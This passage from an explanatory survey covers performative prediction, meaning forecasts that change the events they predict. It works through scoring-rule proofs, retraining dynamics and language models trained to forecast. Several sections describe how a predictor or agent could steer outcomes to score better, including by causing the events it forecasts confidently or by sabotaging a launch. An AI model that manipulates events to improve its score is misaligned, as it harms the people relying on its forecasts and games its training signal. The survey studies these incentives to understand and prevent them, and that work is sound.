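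When people respond in the direction of the forecast, the steering term pushes forecasts above 50% towards 100% and forecasts below 50% towards 0%. If people react against the forecast, f′ is negative and the forecast shifts the other way, but the shift still makes the event more predictable. Suppose 60% is again the only accurate forecast, but each ten-point increase in the forecast now lowers the true chance by four points. The best-scoring forecast is then about 58%, which raises the true chance to about 61%.

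Oesterheld and colleagues derive the same two-part gradient for any proper scoring rule, provided the functions involved are smooth. The steering term is f′(p) multiplied by the slope of an accurate forecaster's expected score. Changing from the Brier score to the logarithmic score therefore changes the size of this term but does not remove it.

Ordinary supervised learning on recorded data leaves out the steering term because each outcome y is a fixed number in a file. The software differentiates (p − y)² with y held constant and gets 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − f(p)) over many outcomes that follow forecast p.

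Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, call this a stop-gradient, after the programming command that tells software to treat a quantity as constant. They show that it can persist even when the system's forecasts change the live events it predicts. This depends on whether each update holds the observed outcome fixed. Finnveden's live machine would therefore have no built-in push towards predictability if its developers trained it in the usual supervised way, although it could still drift to a self-fulfilling forecast.

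The steering term comes back if developers use a policy gradient, a common form of reinforcement learning. The system tries different forecasts at random, and training makes the ones that score well more common, whatever the reason for their score. In the ballot example, the 80% forecast would gradually come to dominate. The signal is weak, though, because individual results vary so much that it would take about 5,500 votes under each forecast for the 80% forecast's advantage over the 60% forecast to exceed two standard errors.

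*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which the training method affects who lives. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it, so every forecast for them is wrong. Gradient descent that treats the outcome as fixed never settles, because it raises the forecast when it is below the threshold and more patients die than predicted, then lowers it when it is above the threshold and fewer die. A predictor that minimised its loss while accounting for its effect on the outcome would report exactly 70%, and none of these patients would get the extra care. Its expected Brier loss would be 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast above the threshold.

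### Four ways in which steering could still arise

If ordinary training leaves out the steering term, a predictor would have to acquire the behaviour in some other way. Hudson lists four possibilities.

A predictor might search over its possible outputs for the one with the best expected score. Developers could build this in deliberately, for example by having a system draft several forecasts, estimate how readers would react to each and publish the one likely to score best. Such a system avoids Maxwell's endless simulation because it never has to predict its own choice, only what would happen if it published 60%, then 70%, and so on.

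Training could also produce a network that searches over possible forecasts, but such a network would not necessarily steer. It might look for the forecast that best matches what it thinks will happen, instead of the one that would have the lowest error after publication. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a predictor in which one part matches the forecast to the system's beliefs and another updates those beliefs in response to the forecast. This predictor can settle only on an accurate forecast. Current language models that reason at length before answering can consider several forecasts and their likely effects, so steering through search would not need any new capability, but the model would have to choose among forecasts by expected score, which is a much more specific habit than considering them.

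Selection by something other than gradients could have the same effect. Hudson mentions economic competition and population-based training, which trains many models side by side and copies the best performers. Treutlein and Hudson add searches over training settings that keep the settings with the lowest total error. These can favour steering if the candidates differ in how they affect their own data and selection goes on long enough for those differences to affect which candidates are kept. This is plausible for recommenders, since companies compare versions of them on live users. It is much less plausible when developers choose between language models using a fixed set of test questions, because no model can change the answers. Selection for steering is also weaker if rival versions serve the same people, because each version then benefits when another makes those people more predictable.

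The third possibility is that a model trained only on historical data learns the wrong rule and follows it in a setting where it has influence. Hudson's 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* specifies that the model knows about this influence. In historical data, "say what will happen" and "say whatever will have the lowest error" always recommend the same forecast, so a model following either rule would do equally well in training. The rules differ only once people act on the forecasts.

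A summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* records the worry of Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that systems trained to predict, say, human preferences will look for ways to make prediction easier. Quintin Pope replies that these systems predict without wanting to, just as people see without organising their lives around seeing well. Pope's view better fits how gradients shape a model, since supervised training doesn't reward caring about future error, though training on historical data doesn't penalise it either. Current models could therefore start to steer in this way, and testing them where their forecasts have effects would show whether they do.

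Hudson's last possibility is that developers will build powerful models by some future method that does not use gradients. The likelihood that this would cause steering is hard to judge without knowing the method. It could reward steering, for the same reason that selection can, if it scores candidate models on events they have influenced, but not if it scores them only on a fixed record.

### Language models trained on forecasting questions

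Reinforcement learning does not fit neatly into Hudson's list because it uses gradients but can restore the term that supervised learning omits. Developers now use it to train many language models to forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards its agents with the negative Brier score, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 forecasting samples and 2,000 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

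These questions already had answers, so a prediction could not change them. The response function is therefore flat (f′ = 0), and steering cannot improve the score whatever algorithm the developers use. *AlphaBet* includes a proof that the policy with the highest training reward also forecasts best. It defines a perfect forecast as a probability based on a dated collection of documents, which the agent's answer cannot alter.

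Training on live questions comes closer to Finnveden's machine. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks agents each evening about 500 events due the next day. The agents search the web and give probabilities. The following evening, the system looks up what happened, scores the stored forecasts and updates the models. Three open-source models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

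Here the outcome does come after the forecast, but that alone doesn't create an incentive to steer. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F, and a stored forecast can't change the weather. The incentive would appear if developers ran the same loop on forecasts that voters, investors or officials read before the event.

Even then, a common training method would remove much of the incentive to steer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome. If one forecast makes the event more predictable, the others benefit about as much, so the forecast that influenced the event gains almost no advantage.

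That protection does not extend to agents that can take other actions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that reinforcement learning can shape an agent's intermediate actions as well as its final forecast. If an agent causes an unlikely event in one attempt and forecasts it confidently, that attempt will score higher than others that did not predict it. This is the same problem as in the economist's market for surprises, and comparing attempts with each other makes it worse. FutureWorld's agents can act only by searching the web, so they have little scope to cause the events they forecast.

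The steering term pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, but ordinary overtraining can do the same, so extreme forecasts alone do not show steering. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models rewarded on outcomes can drift to these extremes after enough passes through the data, and suggests remedies such as stopping training early. A confident forecast on a question that was settled before training cannot be an attempt to influence the answer.

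### Language models as active inference agents with a slow loop

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) starts from active inference and reaches a more worrying conclusion. It argues that language models already have most of what the theory describes. The text a model trains on serves as its sensory input, and training reduces the error in its predictions of that text. Its outputs serve as actions, because people publish them, follow plans that contain them, feed them into other software and absorb ideas from them. Some of the results become new text on the internet, so a model has at least one way it could bring the world's text closer to its predictions.

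Kulveit and colleagues thought that language models in 2023 mostly lacked a quick way to observe the results of their actions. An animal sees the result of a movement at once, whereas developers trained a new generation of language models only about once a year. They expected developers to close this gap for commercial reasons, and listed three ways to do so, from the loosest feedback to the tightest: training new models on web text that earlier models wrote, fine-tuning models on their conversations with users, and updating a model continuously from its own outputs and users' replies. They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their predictions, without anyone setting out to make them more like agents.

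The analogy shows that a text predictor can have effects, but it explains less well why the predictor would choose its outputs for those effects. An active inference agent selects actions by how much surprise it expects them to bring. A language model in pretraining does nothing like this, because it is scored on text that already exists. If an earlier model wrote some of that text, the new model will learn to predict the earlier model's habits, and the two may drift towards a shared style, as Kosoy's machine drifted to B. But the update still treats the text as fixed, so it does not reward the earlier model for having written something predictable. A faster feedback loop would speed up the drift without adding that reward.

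In a conversation, a model's own words become part of the text it continues, so it could make later words easier to predict by writing something dull. Pretraining does not train it to do this, because the next word always comes from the document, regardless of what the model would have written.

Animals also differ from language models in what they predict, as *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) describes. A language model bases its predictions on the preceding text and the statistics of language. An animal's predictions also depend on a requirement that its future sensations stay within the range it needs to survive. This requirement is the kind of prior preference that makes creatures leave the dark room, and next-word prediction does not supply it. A language model with a fully closed loop would be more like the creature with a learned model, which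 comes to expect whatever it keeps seeing.

Since 2023, developers have considerably tightened the feedback loop between models' outputs and their training. FutureWorld updates its models daily. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) suggests that today's foundation models arguably already train with agent-like mechanisms, such as action tokens within their written reasoning. Most such agents are rewarded for completing tasks, so an agent that gets a program to work earns no extra reward if the result was easy to predict.

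A few agents are now also rewarded for accurate predictions. *WMLLM* (2026) describes an agent for optimisation problems that must predict the consequences of each solution before trying it, and its prediction error is a direct part of its learning signal. Such an agent can reduce this error by learning how solutions behave, or by proposing solutions whose results are easy to predict. Solutions chosen for their predictability will usually do worse on the problem itself, so how much the agent gains from proposing them depends on how heavily the developers weight prediction error against solution quality.

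## Proofs about which forecast scores best when forecasts change outcomes

Mathematics can settle which forecast has the best expected score if the forecaster knows how people will respond to each forecast it might make. This is a narrower question than whether training would produce a system that steers outcomes, which is partly empirical. Which forecast scores best depends partly on whether any forecast can be right once people have heard it.

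### Whether a correct public forecast exists

The original argument that nobody could correctly forecast social events in public was a regress. A forecaster publishes a number, people's reactions make it wrong, the forecaster corrects for those reactions, and people then react to the correction. Grunberg and Modigliani describe this regress in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to a philosopher who they thought had misunderstood their theorem.

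The theorem comes from Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Simon published a similar argument the same year. The theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast if f is continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several quantities at once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Grunberg and Modigliani applied the idea to prices, while Simon applied it to elections, where a forecast may draw voters to the leader or the underdog.

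The regress can still happen when a correct forecast exists. Suppose a forecast of 60% would be correct, but near that point each extra point in the forecast lowers the true chance by 1.5 points. A forecast of 62% makes the chance 57%. Publishing 57% raises it to 64.5%, and publishing 64.5% lowers it to about 53%. Each correction makes the error larger, although 60% would have been correct if published at the start.

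To go straight to 60%, the forecaster has to know f. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. In the ballot example, suppose the measure would have had a 50% chance of passing with no forecast, and that a half-believed forecast has half the effect of a fully believed one. The correct forecast is then about 54% instead of 60%. There may also be no correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

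A jump in the response can also leave no correct forecast, as in the earlier Covid-19 example, where any forecast above 50% triggers social distancing that always works. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that randomising helps. A forecaster who says 50% half the time and 51% the other half will see many cases half the time, so the forecasts match the outcomes on average. But many cases always follow a forecast of 50% and never follow one of 51%, so the forecasts look calibrated only to someone who treats the two as the same. The paper's general result similarly covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast. Within that limit, the method works for any response function, even if the forecaster does not know the function in advance.

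Accuracy after publication is also weak evidence that the forecaster understood the situation. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) describes a hypothetical election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will toss coins. Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9%. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and the announcement itself raises Jones's chance above 99.9% by bringing out 18 extra Jones voters.

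Accuracy also does not guarantee a good score. Suppose the probability of an event always equals the forecast, so that f(p) = p. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, the highest possible in this case, while one who always says 100% has a loss of zero. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every calibration test of this kind and still have the highest possible loss.

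### Why the accurate forecast rarely scores best

Oesterheld and colleagues study a forecaster that knows f and picks the forecast with the best expected score. Their proofs use a description of proper scoring rules by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery. Let G(p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast p, where a score is a loss with its sign reversed. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). Under any strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex, which means its graph curves upwards like a bowl.

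Making a forecast p amounts to choosing the straight line that touches this graph at p. The expected score is the height of that line at the true chance. No such line rises above the graph, so a forecaster who can't affect the true chance does best with the line that touches the graph at the true chance, which corresponds to the honest forecast. A forecaster who can affect the true chance chooses both the line and the point where its height is measured.

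The first theorem is that, for every strictly proper rule and every probability p* between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which p* is the only accurate forecast and yet some other forecast scores better. The proof starts with a response function that makes the true chance equal to whatever is forecast. Because G is strictly convex, some other forecast p′ then scores better than p*. Weakening the response slightly, so that the true chance is always a little closer to p* than any other forecast is, leaves p* as the only accurate forecast. This barely changes the score of p′, so p′ still scores better. For example, if p* is 60% and the true chance moves 0.9 points for each point the forecast moves, a forecast of 100% produces a true chance of 96%. Its expected Brier loss is 0.04, against 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 60%.

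A second theorem draws f at random from a broad family of smooth functions, so it doesn't rely on specially chosen worlds. It shows that the probability that the best-scoring forecast is accurate and strictly between 0% and 100% is zero. At an accurate forecast in that range, the accuracy part of the gradient is zero, so the forecast can be best only if the steering part is zero too. That requires either that small changes in the forecast don't affect the event at that point, or that G is flat there, which for the Brier score is true only at 50%. A random smooth function almost never has a fixed point where either condition holds.

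The theorem is about random functions, not the forecasts people usually make. The family gives zero probability to a flat response function, where the forecast has no effect on the outcome, so the theorem does not apply to weather forecasts. It also does not give the size of the error, and a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% can still be both accurate and best.

Both theorems assume a forecaster that already knows f and maximises its score, taking its own influence on the outcome into account. They therefore prove that such a forecaster has an incentive to steer the outcome, but not that training would produce one.

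### How large the error can be

If the best-scoring forecast is strictly between 0% and 100%, the accuracy and steering parts of the gradient must cancel. This gives the exact error:

p − f(p) = f′(p) G′(p) / G″(p).

Taking the worst case for each factor gives the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove for any number of outcomes:

error ≤ L_f L_G / γ.

L_f is the most that the true chance can move per point of change in the forecast. L_G is the steepest slope of G, and so the most that an honest forecaster's score can improve per point of change in the true chance. γ is the smallest curvature of G, and measures how heavily the rule penalises small errors where it penalises them least.

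For a yes/no event under the Brier score, L_G is 1 and γ is 2, so the error can't exceed half of L_f. In the ballot example, L_f is 0.4, so the error can be at most 20 percentage points. The best-scoring forecast in that example, 80%, was 12 points too high. If the only accurate forecast had been two-thirds, the best-scoring forecast would have been 100% and the true chance 80%, an error of the full 20 points.

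Under the logarithmic score, the slope of G has no upper limit, so the general bound doesn't help. The exact formula still gives a maximum error of about 0.22 L_f, less than half the Brier figure. But near 0% and 100%, an error that is small in percentage points can be large as a ratio. The difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of disaster matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure against it.

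People may also react against confident forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an election in which a near-certain forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home, which pulls the true chance towards 50%. Suppose the favourite would have a 90% chance if the forecast were 50%. Under Chan's formula, a forecast of about 78% would then be accurate, but a forecast of about 70% gets the best Brier score and makes the true chance 83%. The forecaster scores better by understating the favourite's chance because this makes the favourite's victory more certain.

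A forecast can have a large effect on the outcome and still have a small error. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a response function that has a slope just below 1 up to 80% and is flat above that. With a slope of 0.97, the only accurate forecast is 80%. A forecast of 0% lowers the true chance to 2.4%, so it is wrong by only 2.4 points, and its expected Brier loss is 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the accurate forecast. The best-scoring forecast therefore makes a likely event very unlikely, yet it would look almost perfectly accurate to someone checking forecasts against outcomes.

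When L_f is below 1, there is only one accurate forecast, and the best-scoring forecast is no further from it than the error bound divided by 1 − L_f. This limit becomes useless as L_f approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some response function with L_f below 1 puts the best-scoring forecast almost as far from the accurate one as a probability can be.

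### Rules that keep the error small

The exact formula shows that the error can be reduced by choosing a rule whose slope is small compared with its curvature everywhere. For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, in which G(p) is proportional to e^(Kp). Its slope divided by its curvature is 1/K at every probability, so the error is at most L_f/K. A large enough K makes the error as small as desired.

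With L_f at 0.4, setting K to 40 keeps the error within one point. For the ballot measure, the three rules compare as follows.

| Scoring rule | Best-scoring forecast | True chance afterwards | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| Logarithmic | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| Exponential, K = 40 | 61.7% | 60.7% | 1 |

The drawback of this exponential rule is that the penalty for an error of a given size grows steeply with the true chance of the event. The penalty is about 790 times as large when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one half, and about 485 million times as large at 75% as at 25%. A model trained this way might learn to forecast likely events well and neglect the rest, and a company could hardly pay human forecasters amounts that vary this much.

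Another theorem shows that no proper rule can avoid this. If a proper rule keeps the error below a given size for every response function with a given L_f, its stakes must vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Keeping the best-scoring forecast close to the only accurate one is harder still when the public responds strongly. For a slope of 0.97, the exponential rule guarantees that the two are within one percentage point of each other only if K is at least about 3,200. The stakes at a forecast of two-thirds would then be about 10²³⁴ times those at one half.

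With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all response functions with a given L_f. A forecast of three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. Each forecast now corresponds to a plane that touches the surface, instead of a line. Every plane is level in some direction, so moving the true probabilities in that direction leaves the forecast's expected score unchanged. If a misleading forecast in that direction causes people to make the outcome more predictable, the forecaster gains.

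Suppose candidate A has a 60% chance of winning an election, while B and C have 20% each. If the forecast shows a gap between B and C, some of their supporters switch to A. Under a Brier score that adds the squared errors for all three candidates, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.56. A forecast of 60%, 30% and 10% raises A's chance to 70% and lowers B's and C's to 15% each, and its expected loss is 0.50. The forecaster therefore gains by misreporting B's and C's chances, without changing the forecast for A.

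The proof shows that the contour lines of G, along which accurate forecasts all score the same, can't curve sharply everywhere. If they did, a rule could penalise sideways errors heavily. But at least one contour line encloses a circle of fixed size, and part of any such line must be nearly straight. On that part, a response function can reward sideways errors whatever the rule.

However, the error this proof forces is small. When the forecast has only a weak influence, the forced error is about 1.3% of L_f, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point if L_f is 0.1. The theorem shows that no rule can be arbitrarily accurate, but one accurate enough for most practical purposes might still exist.

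Oesterheld and colleagues also estimated the typical error under the Brier score by simulating worlds with five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and searched for the best-scoring forecast in each, abandoning 52 searches that took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the mean error was 0.100 and the median 0.076, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. An error of 0.100 could mean, for example, overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount.

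The general bound was usually far above the actual error. Errors tended to be larger when the accurate forecast strongly favoured some outcomes, and this predicted the error better than the strength of the forecast's influence did. The simulated forecasts were also rather influential. The line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results implies an average L_f of about 0.56, compared with 0.4 in the ballot example. The simulation therefore shows that substantial errors are common when forecasts have a lot of influence, but most real forecasts probably have much less influence.

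### Forecasters who can act on the outcome

So far the forecaster has affected the event only by publishing a number. A forecaster who can also act can improve the score more easily, without misreporting anything. In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) study a worker who forecasts when she will take a photograph the next day. Working in daylight is worth 10 to her if it is sunny, 5 if it is cloudy and 0 if it rains. Working at night is worth 0, 5 and 8 in the same conditions. The chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%.

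Her employer also pays her up to 5 for accuracy, using a strictly proper rule. She might plan to work by day if it is sunny, at night if it rains, and to toss a coin if it is cloudy. She would then forecast an 80% chance of daytime work. But that forecast pays 4.85 if she works by day and only 1.21 if she works at night, so on a cloudy day she would no longer want to toss the coin. Her best choice is to work by day whenever it doesn't rain and to forecast 90%.

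Oka and colleagues prove that if a scoring rule is strictly proper, the worker's best forecast is always one she will want to fulfil, and that any other rule fails to ensure this for some worker. Whatever she plans to do, a strictly proper rule pays her most for reporting that plan honestly. Her forecast alone does not change the odds, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

She has a reason to become more predictable. If the maximum payment rises from 5 to 10, her best choice is to forecast daytime work with certainty and take the photograph by day even if it rains, although she would much rather wait until night in that case. That plan is worth 18 to her on average, compared with 17.86 for forecasting 90% and waiting for night when it rains. This incentive suits an employer who wants to know when people will work, but it could also lead an employee to sabotage a product launch.

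Shi and colleagues characterise the proper scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for harming whoever pays for the forecasts. In a simple example, a company pays an employee a bonus of 1 if a product ships on time, and subtracts the Brier loss of the employee's forecast whether or not it does. An employee who forecasts a 60% chance of a delay then receives −0.16 if the product is delayed and 0.64 if it ships on time, so they no longer gain by sabotaging the launch. The bonus must be at least 1, because with a smaller bonus an employee who forecast a certain delay would gain by causing it.

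Each forecaster needs a separate bonus, since any of them might be able to cause the failure. Shi and colleagues prove that, with n forecasters, a scheme that never rewards harmful actions may have to pay out roughly n times as much as one that sometimes does. They find a similar extra cost when the scheme's designer is unsure what the company wants.

The bonus pays employees to steer towards an on-time launch, so it doesn't help someone who wants forecasters to leave the event alone.

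## Proofs about where repeated retraining ends up

A forecaster who knows how people will respond can pick the best-scoring forecast directly, but the developers of a real predictor rarely know this. They usually publish the model's predictions, collect new data, retrain the model and repeat. Much of the theory of performative prediction is about where this process leads.

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of the data once that model is in use. A bank's credit model can change who defaults, because the bank charges more interest to applicants whom the model rates as risky. It can also change the applications, because people learn what improves their rating.

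A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data produced by deploying it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that developers can check stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the new model beats the old one. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is much harder to check because it depends on what would have happened under every other model.

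The ballot measure is an instance of the 2020 paper's biased-coin example, which gives formulas for the stable and optimal forecasts. A forecast of 50% would give the measure a 56% chance, a margin of 6 points above even. The stable margin is 6/(1 − 0.4) = 10 points, so the stable forecast is an accurate 60%. The optimal margin is 6/(1 − 2 × 0.4) = 30 points, which makes the optimal forecast an inflated 80%.

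### Repeated risk minimisation

Perdomo and colleagues call full retraining "repeated risk minimisation". In each round, the developers deploy a model, collect the resulting data, and find the model with the lowest loss on those data, which they deploy in the next round. They treat the data as fixed while they search for that model.

For a single forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best fit to data collected under forecast p is the true chance f(p). If each round includes enough votes to measure that chance, retraining replaces p with f(p). The ballot forecast starts at 50%, moves to 56%, 58.4% and 59.4% over the next three rounds, and approaches 60%. Each round removes 60% of the remaining error.

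Retraining also moves the forecast away from 80%, the one that scores best. It goes to 68%, then 63.2%, and on towards 60%, while the expected Brier loss rises from 0.232 to 0.240. Each round picks the forecast that best fits the latest data, without comparing the loss at 80% with the loss at 60%.

The general convergence theorem depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model. The smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The strong convexity, γ, is the least that the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ and moves the minimum by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so retraining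 converges to a single stable model from any starting point. For the Brier score, β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ equals ε, which is 0.4 for the ballot measure and meets the condition.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for taking one gradient step per round instead of retraining fully, with a stricter limit on sensitivity. They also show that the assumptions are necessary. If the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, even slight feedback can make retraining alternate between two extreme models forever.

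Another theorem bounds the distance between any stable model and any optimal one by 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the ballot example, L is 1, so the bound is 40 percentage points, twice the actual distance.

### When the stable forecast scores worst

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that retraining can converge to the model with the highest loss of all. So despite the bound above, convergence alone doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal score.

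Forecasting provides a simple example. Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 50% when the forecast is 50%, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.8 points to that chance. The only accurate forecast is 50%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.25, but every other forecast has a lower loss. A forecast of 100%, for instance, makes the true chance 90% and has a loss of only 0.10. Yet repeated retraining moves a forecast of 90% to 82%, 75.6%, 70.5% and eventually towards 50%, and the loss rises each round.

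Retraining therefore has no general tendency to make events predictable. In this example it ends at the outcome that is hardest to predict, although there are easier ones on both sides.

Miller and colleagues regard this as a failure, because they want the lowest loss that a deployed model can achieve. They compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their views. Oesterheld and colleagues regard stability more favourably, because under a strictly proper scoring rule a stable forecast is always accurate. A reader who wants to know the state of the race is better served by the 50% forecast, even though it scores poorly. For credit decisions, a lender might reasonably prefer the optimal model, which takes account of how applicants will try to game it.

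### The bank run again

The ballot measure and the even race each have only one accurate forecast. The newspaper's bank-run forecast has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%, because Oesterheld and colleagues chose the response function

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper first publishes 50%, retraining lowers the forecast to 47.6%, 44.6% and 41.0%. The forecast reaches about 12% after ten rounds and converges to 10%. If the newspaper first publishes 70%, the forecast rises to 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, reaches 88% after ten rounds, and converges to 90%. Retraining moves the forecast away from 60% because the response there is strong enough to turn an error of one point into an error of about 1.2 points. Near 10% and 90%, retraining shrinks errors.

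A forecaster that minimised the expected Brier loss would also avoid 60%, but only because the other two accurate forecasts have a lower expected loss. If it could also make inaccurate forecasts, it would announce that a run was certain. This would raise the true chance of a run to 94.6% and reduce the expected loss from 0.09 to 0.054.

Retraining does not favour a run in this way. Whether the forecast ends at 10% or 90% depends only on which side of 60% it started, and Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that systems trained this way could be safer for that reason. But if the newspaper happened to start at 70%, depositors would be no better off, because retraining would move the forecast towards 90% even with no reward for causing a run. Once there, new data would keep confirming it. A medical model can get stuck in the same way if doctors withhold treatment from patients it predicts will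 do badly.

Because the result depends on the starting point, the operators could also steer the process towards the safer outcome by first publishing 59% instead of 61%, provided they knew roughly where the dividing line was.

### Strong or abrupt feedback

When feedback is stronger than the convergence theorem allows, a stable model may exist but be hard to find. For a single forecast, one can find it by graphing f. For models with many parameters, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, even with squared loss and a linear response. In the worst case, any method that relies on retraining needs exponentially many rounds.

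If people's response to predictions changes abruptly, there may be no stable model. In the Covid-19 example, where any forecast above 50% triggers measures that always work, the forecast alternates between 0% and 100% if the model is retrained on only the latest data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that a mixture of models can still be stable. Their result applies to learning methods with "no regret", meaning that the average loss approaches that of the single model that would have done best on the same data in hindsight. If developers pick at random from all the models that such a method has produced, the mixture becomes stable as the number of rounds grows, however people respond.

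One such method retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest round. If the Covid-19 forecast starts at 0%, it then goes to 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50% and 57%, and gradually approaches 50%, while many cases occur in every other round. In the long run, no fixed forecast would have scored noticeably better over the same rounds. This is a fairly weak guarantee, since anyone who knew the policy could have predicted every round perfectly.

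Where no-regret methods converge depends on how regret is defined. Farina and Perdomo judge the alternatives on data that the deployed models produced, so a method gets no credit for making the data easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues cite earlier work that judges each alternative on the data it would have produced. Under that definition, no-regret methods converge to the performatively optimal forecast.

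Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, addresses strong feedback by adding a penalty on large predictions. He assumes that the average outcome is a "stable signal", which does not depend on the model, plus b times the prediction. In the ballot example, the stable signal is 0.36 and b is 0.4. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining converges whenever b is between 0 and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for any positive b.

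In one of Hardt's examples, clicks on a platform depend 90% on how the model ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. Retraining still ends up tracking quality, because each round removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 22 rounds, about nine-tenths of the initial error is gone.

However, the penalty distorts the predictions. If b is 3 and δ is 6, they settle at a quarter of the stable signal. This preserves the order of the items, which may be enough for a ranking, but a probability forecast must be accurate. Even the order can change if feedback is stronger for some items than others. For example, without a penalty, an item with a stable signal of 0.1 and a b of 0.9 ends at 1.0, ahead of an item with a stable signal of 0.3 and a b of 0.5, which ends at 0.6.

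### Algorithms that optimise through the feedback

Some algorithms are designed to find the performatively optimal model instead of the stable one. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent, which estimates and adds the steering term that ordinary training leaves out.

The algorithm begins with several rounds of ordinary gradient descent. After each round, it records the model's parameters and a summary of the resulting data, such as their average. It then compares these records to estimate how the data change when the model changes. Each later update uses both the usual gradient and this estimate.

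In the ballot example, two rounds would be enough to estimate how the forecast affects the chance. A forecast of 50% produces a 56% chance, and a forecast of 56% produces a 58.4% chance, so each extra point in the forecast adds 0.4 points to the chance. With that estimate, the algorithm would move past 60%, where the forecast matches the chance, and settle at 80%.

Miller and colleagues propose a related two-stage method, which first models how the data respond and then finds the predictor with the lowest loss under that model. They also show that, under a further condition on the response, the loss is bowl-shaped if ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining to converge. The search then cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The ballot measure, at 0.4, is below the corresponding limit of 0.5, while the even race, at 0.8, is above it. For some kinds of response, the loss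 is bowl-shaped however strong the feedback is.

These algorithms show that a system can learn to influence what it predicts without any general ability to plan, if its developers measure how people respond to its predictions and train on that response. But this is unlikely to happen by accident. Performative gradient descent needs records from at least as many deployments as the model has parameters, so it cannot be applied directly to a language model with billions of parameters. It also assumes the developers know the general form of the data distribution and that people react immediately. A follow-up, *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), extends the method to populations that take time to adapt.

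### Models trained on their own outputs

A model can also change its future training data by producing some of it. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a dataset that grows each round by m examples labelled by people and k examples labelled by the current model. After each round, developers train a new model on the whole dataset.

Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of hospital photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely label labels everyone a nurse. If its labels make up half of the next dataset, the share labelled as nurses rises to 83%. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned keeps the share at 67%.

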